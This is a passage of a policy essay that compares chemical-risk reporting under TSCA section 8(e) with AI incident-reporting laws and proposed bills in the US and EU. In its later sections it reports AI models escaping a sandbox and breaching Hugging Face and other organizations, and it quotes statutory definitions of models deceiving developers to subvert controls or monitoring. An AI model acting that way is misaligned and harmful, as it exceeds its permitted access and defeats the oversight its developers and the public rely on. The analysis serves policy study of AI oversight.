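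The gaps in the data were large. Wagner cites a 1984 National Research Council study that found no toxicity testing for more than 38,000 substances, about 80 percent of the toxic substances in commerce. By the late 1990s, three organizations had looked at the chemicals companies made in the largest amounts, which one would expect to be tested the most.

| Who counted | What the count found |
|---|---|
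| Environmental Defense Fund, 1997 | 71 percent lacked the minimum set of data in the major databases |
| EPA, 1998 | Roughly half lacked basic safety information |
| Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1997 | 33 of a sample of 100 lacked sufficient screening data |

The counts differ partly because the organizations asked slightly different questions and the Environmental Defense Fund searched only the major databases. Even by the industry's own count, a third of the most widely produced chemicals had not undergone basic screening more than twenty years after Congress passed TSCA.

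The lack of testing does not show that section 8(e) discouraged it. Tests cost money and were usually not required by law, so many companies would have skipped them even without a duty to report. Wagner's argument is broader and includes EPA's burden of proof, trade secrets and lawsuits. Isolating the effect of section 8(e) would require comparing testing by similar companies with and without the duty, which a count of untested chemicals does not do.

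The history of section 8(e) suggests that the duty itself had a modest effect on testing. DuPont kept testing for decades while the duty was in force and listed 1,380 studies in the 1991 audit. Companies also volunteered in large numbers for the High Production Volume Challenge, which EPA launched in 1998, even though they knew they would have to report any serious new finding. By June 2007 they had sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals, about 1,400 directly and over 860 through international programs, according to EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*.

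The companies that volunteered may have had less to fear than a company testing alone. Their competitors were supplying the same kind of data at the same time, so a bad result on a basic test would not have made one firm look worse just because it had tested. EPA could also have tried to require the tests if no company had volunteered. The program is therefore better evidence that companies will test under some pressure than that the prospect of bad findings doesn't deter them.

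### Ordering companies to test

The most direct answer to the objection is to require companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require firms to disclose what they know, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing.

In the worked example, a duty to test is not enough by itself. If the first company has to run the test, it will still conceal a bad result when the penalty is $10 million or $50 million, and will report it only when the penalty is $150 million. The testing duty keeps a penalty that high from discouraging testing, because the company can no longer choose to skip the test.

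Section 4 of TSCA lets EPA require companies to test chemicals. Before 2016, EPA normally had to issue a formal rule to do this, and it seldom did. The amended law also lets EPA issue orders, which are quicker. EPA has used orders to get data on nine of the next 20 chemicals awaiting a full risk evaluation. It also plans to choose PFAS for testing from more than 20 categories, so that results for one chemical can help EPA assess similar ones.

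EPA can also negotiate testing agreements with companies. Five manufacturers of D4, a silicone chemical used in personal care products, agreed to test for it in and around wastewater treatment plants, and finished in September 2017. The agreement covered water, sediment and wildlife downstream, where companies would have had little commercial reason to test.

EPA has to approve the methods for these tests, which makes it harder for a company to choose a study too small to find anything. But regulators also have to know what to ask for, because a company that passes the required test has no duty to run a more revealing one. Polinsky and Shavell note that bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

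A reporting duty can help with this problem. If a company reports an unexpected finding under section 8(e), EPA may have grounds to order a better test, and the company must submit the result whether it is good or bad.

### The pesticide duty

Pesticide law has combined testing and reporting for decades. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company generally cannot sell a pesticide until EPA has registered it, which requires the company to supply the studies EPA asks for. Section 6(a)(2) then requires the company to submit any additional factual information it has about unreasonable adverse effects. A pesticide maker therefore cannot avoid bad findings by declining to test, at least for the effects EPA requires it to study.

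| | Section 8(e) of TSCA | Section 6(a)(2) of the pesticide act |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before sale | None required by the act itself | A set of studies that EPA specifies |
| Trigger | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | Additional factual information about unreasonable adverse effects, which EPA defines in binding regulations |
| New study of a known effect | Often exempt as corroborating | Reportable if, for example, the effect appears at a lower dose than before |
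| Volume | About 550 reports a year | Studies plus incidents, with minor incidents combined into periodic totals |
| Use | EPA usually has to build its own case for a restriction | EPA can ask for more studies and reconsider the registration |

The reporting triggers in TSCA and the pesticide act look similar, though the pesticide trigger is in one way harder to meet because the act defines "unreasonable" effects by weighing risks against benefits. In practice, companies do not have to do that weighing, because EPA's regulations list what they must report. A toxicity study is reportable if it finds harm in a different organ, at a lower dose, or after a shorter exposure than earlier studies did. Under rules like these, Elementis would have found it much harder to argue that its chromium study only confirmed a known risk.

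The incident reports make the pesticide system larger and noisier, because companies pass on complaints about poisoned pets, dead fish and skin rashes, many of which the product may not have caused. A single report often proves little, but EPA can look for patterns and compare them with the studies it has on file for the same product. By contrast, a section 8(e) report may be the only toxicity information EPA has on an obscure industrial chemical.

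EPA is also in a stronger position to act on pesticides. A pesticide needs a registration to stay on sale, and the company has to defend that registration. If the company does not provide a new study that EPA asks for, EPA can suspend the registration. By contrast, after a section 8(e) report about a chemical already on the market, EPA had to make the case for restricting it.

A testing requirement can still leave large gaps. The 1984 National Research Council study found no toxicity information for 38 percent of pesticides and complete testing for only 10 percent. Wagner explains that many older products had come onto the market before the stricter rules and stayed there. Even so, 38 percent is much lower than the 80 percent for toxic substances in general. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with the law, since a company has to know something about a pesticide's effects on pests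 to sell it.

### Making ignorance expensive

Courts can discourage ignorance without requiring specific tests by holding companies responsible for what they should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 case about an insulation worker with asbestos disease, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. In the worked example, suppose the first company expects to pay an extra $8 million for any hazard that a reasonable test would have revealed. Not testing then costs it $1.6 million on average, slightly more than the $1.5 million it would lose by testing and reporting.

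Under Section 8(e), EPA's "prudent person" standard applies to a company that leaves a laboratory report unread, but not to one that never commissions the study. Lawsuits can hold a company that never tested liable, but only if someone can connect an illness with a chemical, often decades later. Liability is therefore weakest for common diseases with many causes, which are also the diseases that testing would be most useful for predicting.

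The fear of cleanup costs can encourage or discourage testing of contaminated land. Wagner notes that it leads buyers to have suspicious land tested before they purchase it, and a law passed in 2002 protects innocent buyers who made "all appropriate inquiries." The same fear may lead an owner who already suspects contamination to keep the land and never test it, because an owner can't respond to a bad result by backing out of the purchase, as a buyer can.

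A government can also try to reduce what reporting costs a company. If reporting cost the first company $2 million instead of $10 million, a $50 million penalty would lead it to test and report instead of not testing. But EPA has little control over that cost, because most of it comes from customers and lawsuits. The agency could lower the cost by keeping reports secret, but then the neighbors would learn nothing from them.

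Reduced penalties for companies that report late, as in the 1991 audit and 3M's later one, help bring out results that companies already have, but they don't encourage new testing. A company that reports on time owes no penalty, so it gains nothing from a discount. Of the companies in the example, the one that tested, hid the hazard and waited would benefit most. If companies come to expect an amnesty every few years, the discount also lowers the penalty they can expect for concealing a result today.

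## What must AI developers report to governments today?

AI developers have few duties to report dangers to governments, and most of those duties begin only after an incident. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law that requires such reports. California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. The European Union has had a reporting duty since August 2025. None of the three state laws clearly requires a company to tell the government if it tests an AI model already on sale and finds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

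### The federal order of 2023

The federal government briefly had a broader requirement. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful AI models. Until the department chose another threshold, these were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

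Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. The order named several dangers to test for, including help with biological weapons and the discovery of exploitable software flaws.

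The order required a company to send the relevant red-team results whether they were good or bad, so the company did not first have to decide, as DuPont had to, whether a result was serious enough to report. Officials could have combined several weak warnings that the company had dismissed one at a time. But like section 8(e), the order did not itself require companies to run the tests.

The order was also easy to undo. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

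### Critical safety incidents in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

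Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorization, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
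- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

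The first three definitions require someone to have suffered harm. If a thief copied a powerful model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not meet the first definition, even though a warning would be most useful then. The fourth definition requires no harm, but it covers only one kind of behavior. A test showing that a model is very good at designing pathogens would not meet it.

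The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike EPA's guidance on section 8(e), California's SB 53 does not explain whose discovery counts, so a developer could argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigators finished their work.

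A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no matching fine. The maximum penalty under Section 8(e) is now about $50,000 a day, so a 20-day delay could cost as much as California's maximum for one violation. Count 1 against DuPont covered 7,204 days. At today's federal rate, the maximum for that delay would be about $360 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation.

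California also exempts the reports from its public records law, though Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized totals.

### Findings before an incident

Other provisions of SB 53 can get a bad finding reported earlier. The most important requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. This covers unreleased models that the company's staff are already using, for example to write software. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where developers confidentially submit both these summaries and incident reports.

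A developer must summarize its assessments whether or not they are alarming, so this duty resembles the 2023 order more than section 8(e). But Cal OES receives only a summary, and the law does not specify how much detail it must contain. The normal interval is three months, so a finding made the day after one summary could wait until the next. The developer can also choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing. The summaries cover risk from internal use of the model, not from what customers might do with it.

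For released models, California relies on publication. A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A serious finding made before release should therefore appear in some form, though the company may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. But if the company makes a more serious finding a month after release, it does not have to publish another report until it releases another new or substantially modified model.

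Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework need not disclose any particular danger. It is useful mainly because outsiders can compare it with the company's conduct. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its framework. The group said that a new model had crossed OpenAI's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI had apparently released it without the required safeguards. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model.

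A ban on misleading statements may close part of the gap after release. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had found a serious danger would risk breaking the ban if it kept announcing that the model was harmless, but it could stop making announcements.

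SB 53 lets some employees report more than their employers must. It protects "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

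EPA's guidance on section 8(e) makes more people responsible for reporting, because any employee who can understand a finding's significance may have a duty to report it. In California, an engineer who discovers a danger by chance is not a covered employee if their job does not involve such risks. The state's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but a danger may not count as a violation if the company has no duty to disclose it.

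### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), lawmakers had replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. The act's definition of a critical safety incident, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, ends with the same clause about deceptive models and exception for evaluations as California's.

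The biggest change is to the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York also makes it harder for developers to delay the start of that period. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* says the 72 hours run from when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. This belief concerns whether an incident has happened, not whether a model is dangerous, although the wording resembles section 8(e)'s "reasonably supports."

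Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Unlike Cal OES, the office can write rules, and it may add duties such as follow-up reports after an incident. It will publish anonymized annual reports starting in 2028. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, in 2026. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as modeled on those of California and New York. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The deadline drops to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. As in California, large developers must also send the agency regular summaries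 of their internal-use risk assessments. The maximum penalties match New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that they apply to failing to obtain an audit as well as failing to report.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they are complying, and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. California left such audits out of SB 53, and EPA's 1991 program and 3M's later audit were voluntary. If an auditor finds that a company ignored its own test results, the audit may reveal a danger that the duty to report incidents would have missed, though perhaps a year after the company learned of it.

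### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the act.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single serious injury could therefore be reportable even if the model contributed only indirectly. This definition is much broader than California's, but the duty to report still begins only after harm or a breach of rights has occurred.

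The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, explains what "without undue delay" means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance with the act another way. The reporting deadlines depend on the harm and start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
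|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A signatory must report even when it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although the act's definition of a serious incident does not list them. If a breach led to none of the listed harms, a company that suffered or caused it could argue that the code requires more than the act does.

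Another duty in the code comes closer to section 8(e). Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a detailed report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been materially undermined. A bad test result after release could therefore require an update even if no incident has occurred. However, the company judges whether its justification still holds, much as DuPont judged whether its evidence amounted to a substantial risk.

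The duty under Article 55 began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking it until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might help a company notice a danger, but they do not commit the company to telling the government about it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

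The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these moves is a statute. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. The reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois therefore still stand.

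Congress could override state reporting laws. A draft bill in June 2026 would have required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to federal and state regulators within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting. But on November 19 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January.

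It may be hard to tell which law is more protective. Suppose Congress adopted a broad definition of a reportable incident and a 15-day deadline. New York's definition would be narrower, but its deadline would be 12 days shorter. A court might have to decide whether New York's deadline still applied to incidents that both laws covered.

More states may also act. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on incident reporting earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

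### How the duties compare with section 8(e)

The table leaves out the White House accord because it has no reporting trigger. It also leaves out the model reports and frameworks because companies publish them on release or on a schedule, not in response to a finding.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Publication | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 8(e) | Makers, importers, processors and distributors of chemicals | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days, or at once in an emergency | EPA | Online, without confidential parts | About $50,000 a day, and possible prosecution |
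| California, incidents | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Cal OES, or another authority if danger is imminent | Yearly anonymized totals to lawmakers | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California, internal use | Large frontier developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES | None | $1 million per violation |
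| New York, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Department of Financial Services, or another authority if danger is imminent | Yearly anonymized report from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly aggregated report | $1 million, then $3 million |
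| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Not routine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| US order of 2023, revoked | Developers of the most powerful models | Relevant red-team results | Ongoing | Commerce Department | None | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |

A defined event triggers each of the incident-reporting duties. This is true even of the part of the state definition that concerns deceptive models, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt. California's and Illinois's internal-use summaries and the EU code's updates can reveal an adverse finding before any harm occurs, as could the 2023 order while it was in force.

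A company's duty to report that its model could help someone make a biological weapon depends partly on whether it has released the model. If the company is only using the model internally, California should learn of the finding in the next summary, provided the company treats it as a risk from internal use. If the company is about to release the model, the public should learn of the finding in the model report. If it released the model last month and nobody has yet misused it, the company has no critical safety incident, new release or internal-use risk to report. In that case, a signatory to the EU code would probably still have to update its report to the AI Office. A chemical company with comparable evidence about a solvent would have 30 days to inform EPA.

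California's lawmakers seem to have wanted SB 53 to require more reporting than it does. They wrote in the law that timely incident reports would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. Such a capability usually shows up in tests before it kills anyone, but most of the law's definition of an incident depends on injury or death. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

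### Four disclosures in 2026

Four events in 2026 were early tests of these duties. The dates below are when a report on each event would have been due if it had been reportable. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline was not yet in force.

| Event | Developer learned of it | Disclosure | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days | New York and Illinois, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 20, according to OpenAI | July | July 25 | August 4 | July 23 |
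| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | August | Government told September 10 | August 6 to September 5 | August 16 to September 15 | August 4 to September 3 |
| Anthropic's breaches, dating back to April | Date unclear | July 30 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's event in May | Date unclear | Confirmed in September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on July 16 that someone had breached its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own AI systems were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly before the end of the month. The public therefore knew about the breach before California's 15-day reporting period ended.

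California did not think OpenAI had to report the breach. On August 10 a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The first three definitions do seem to rule it out, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

The fourth definition is less clear. SB 53's evaluation exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Whether the definition applied therefore depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI itself, and whether this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Independent investigators published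 evidence on the first point in late August, more than two weeks after the official testified. Cal OES may still be right, but the exception alone is not enough to show that.

The EU code's five-day deadline seems to fit better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether the breach also caused one of the harms listed in the act. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is unclear whether it told the AI Office. In any case, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

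The date of discovery may also be open to dispute. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May but limited the outside investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the problem. If California had required a report, the deadline might have depended on facts that only OpenAI could supply.

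On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that inadequate safeguards created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that the breach was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. Press accounts of the suit do not mention a failure to report under SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI has asked the state to extend that law to serious incidents during training and evaluation.

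The Medicare case shows how much the length of a reporting deadline can matter. The access took place on June 18. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10. Under a 15-day rule, the report would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after August 26. Under New York's 72-hour rule or the EU code's five-day rule, it would have been late even if OpenAI had learned of the access on August 31.

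But probably none of these laws required a report. California's duty applies only if there was an injury, a catastrophic harm or deception of the kind in the fourth definition. The EU code might apply if the access was a serious cybersecurity breach, but the act may not cover an incident whose effects were in Australia. Even if one of these laws applied, it would not have required a report in June, because every deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice it, which was the longest part of the delay.

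On July 30 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations, in incidents going back to April. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. If it had, and Anthropic had known of the first breach in April, a report would have been due by May 15 at the latest. If Anthropic found out on or after July 15, its public disclosure came within 15 days. The EU code might have covered the breaches, but its five-day deadline would also depend on when Anthropic learned of them, which is unclear.

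Google confirmed in September an event that had taken place in May, so the range is wider still for Google. If it had discovered a reportable incident in May, California's deadline would have fallen no later than June 15, and a 72-hour deadline no later than June 3. If it learned of the event only in September, it might have met either deadline. Which law applied would depend on whether anyone was harmed and, under the fourth California definition, on whether the model had deceived Google.

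In July, KQED cautioned that silence from Google and other developers did not mean they had no incidents to disclose. It noted that California requires a hacked company to reveal a data breach, but no similar law requires an AI developer to tell the public when its model causes one. The first annual report from Cal OES, due on January 1, 2027, will cover only incidents the agency has reviewed, so it will not show how many went unreported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

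## How would a substantial-risk reporting duty for AI developers work?

A duty modeled on section 8(e) would require an AI developer to inform the government promptly when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its models poses a substantial risk. The developer would have to report even if the model had not harmed anyone and the developer was not certain that it could. No government has such a law for AI, but researchers and legislators have proposed parts of one.

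### What others have proposed

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed an early plan in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, while the 2023 federal order was still in force. Developers would tell the government about their training runs, safety tests, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. They would also report evidence that a model could deceive people or help make weapons. Independent experts and other developers that submitted their own reports would receive the information about dangers and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues left open what should trigger a report. It could be a date, such as a number of weeks before release, or a risk threshold, which they thought might be harder to define. Section 8(e) uses a risk threshold, and EPA is still rewriting its explanation of that threshold.

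In 2025 several researchers focused on harm after release. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends that developers and the businesses using their models report failures, misuse and unexpected behavior, because the most serious risks often appear only in real use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favors reporting after release and points to the federal systems for vaccine side effects and car defects. Such a system could reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, but it would not collect bad results from a company's own tests.

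In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which comes much closer to section 8(e). In the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, he describes it as a way for the government to learn when something goes wrong. The bill covers more than its title and his description suggest. A developer would have seven days to report that a model could materially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even if nobody had used it that way. It would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

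Other bills of 2026 take different approaches.

| Bill | What a developer would provide | Deadline | Would it cover a dangerous ability that the company finds in its own tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of listed abilities, attempts to evade control, theft of weights and near misses | 7 days | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Reports of critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Only through reports at release and regular summaries on internal use |
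| AI Kill Switch Act | Reports of incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | No |
| American AI Security Act | Access to the model and its safety tests for the National Security Agency (NSA) | Before release | Yes, if the company finds it before release |

The second row comes from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July, before the revision Representative Lori Trahan outlined in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the third bill, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the fourth. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

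None of these proposals appears to draw on section 8(e), so the comparison made here is untested.

### Who would have to report

EPA's page *Reporting Requirements* confirms that section 8(e) has no exemption for small businesses, small volumes or research chemicals. The AI bills, by contrast, start with the most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the act would not cover those models.

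Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department set thresholds based on what models can do. It would also cover a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, if the modified model meets a threshold. This approach seems better, because the company that retrained the model may be the only one that knows what the new version can do.

It is harder to decide whether outside evaluators should also have to report. Under section 8(e), a contract laboratory that finds tumors can leave the reporting to its client. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the AI company Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would make registered evaluators report certain imminent risks themselves within 72 hours. This would give the government a second source of information. In the PFOA case, it got one only because Bilott sued. But developers might show less to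 an evaluator who had to report on them. One compromise would require evaluators to report a finding only if the developer missed its own deadline for reporting it.

An AI developer's duty to report a model's risks should last as long as that model or its successor is in use. Under *Reporting Requirements*, a company that learns of a risk from a chemical it no longer handles does not have to report it. The AI law should not copy this EPA exemption, because developers replace their models so often that many findings will concern an old one. Other people may still be running the old model if the developer has published its weights, and its successor may have the same dangerous ability.

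### A general standard or a fixed list

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate advanced AI, suggests that reporting requirements should probably be quite specific. EPA's vague guidance on contamination, which the agency took twelve years to replace, supports this. The pesticide rules list what companies must report, which leaves much less to argue about.

A list can include only dangers that someone has already thought of. Nobody writing one in 1976 is likely to have included a processing aid for nonstick plastic in umbilical cord blood. Moran's bill covers unlisted dangers only after the Commerce Department adds them by regulation. The government would therefore have to learn about a new kind of danger before anyone had a duty to report it.

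The law could list findings that developers must always report and set a general standard for everything else. The standard should cover findings that suggest a substantial risk "alone or together with other information the developer has." DuPont seems to have judged its findings one at a time, and this wording would make it harder for an AI developer to do the same.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, look to a different general standard, the "materiality" test in securities law. Under that test, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. One advantage is that companies and courts already use the test. But a danger to outsiders may matter little to investors, at least at first, as an analyst's calm reaction to EPA's case against DuPont suggested.

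Some items on the list could come from a company's own safety limits. Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold. The law could require a report whenever a developer reaches either conclusion. DuPont's limit of 1 part per billion for drinking water would have been such a trigger in 1991. A company could respond by raising its thresholds, much as DuPont adopted a more permissive normal range for liver tests, so it should have to report those changes too.

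### Results that contradict an earlier claim

DuPont did not correct its 1981 assurance about birth defects after it had the sheet listing two affected babies, although employees who had relied on the assurance would have wanted to know.

An AI developer should always have to report a result that contradicts what it has told the public or the government about a severe risk. This rule requires less judgment than a "substantial risk" standard, because an official can compare the statement with the result. It would also fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the Act forbids a developer from knowingly making inaccurate statements in its release reports, but a statement that was accurate at release does not violate that ban if a later test contradicts it.

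Companies might respond by making vaguer claims. A statement that a model "showed no significant increase in risk" is hard to contradict. So the rule would work only if release reports had to include specific facts, such as how many times the company ran each test, how often the model gave dangerous help, and which safeguards were on.

The exemption for corroborating information, which decided the Elementis case, should be narrow. A finding that a beginner can get dangerous help from a model in an hour is new information, even if it is already well known that experts can get it after weeks of work. The pesticide rules likewise treat harm at a lower dose as new.

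### Whose knowledge counts, and how soon

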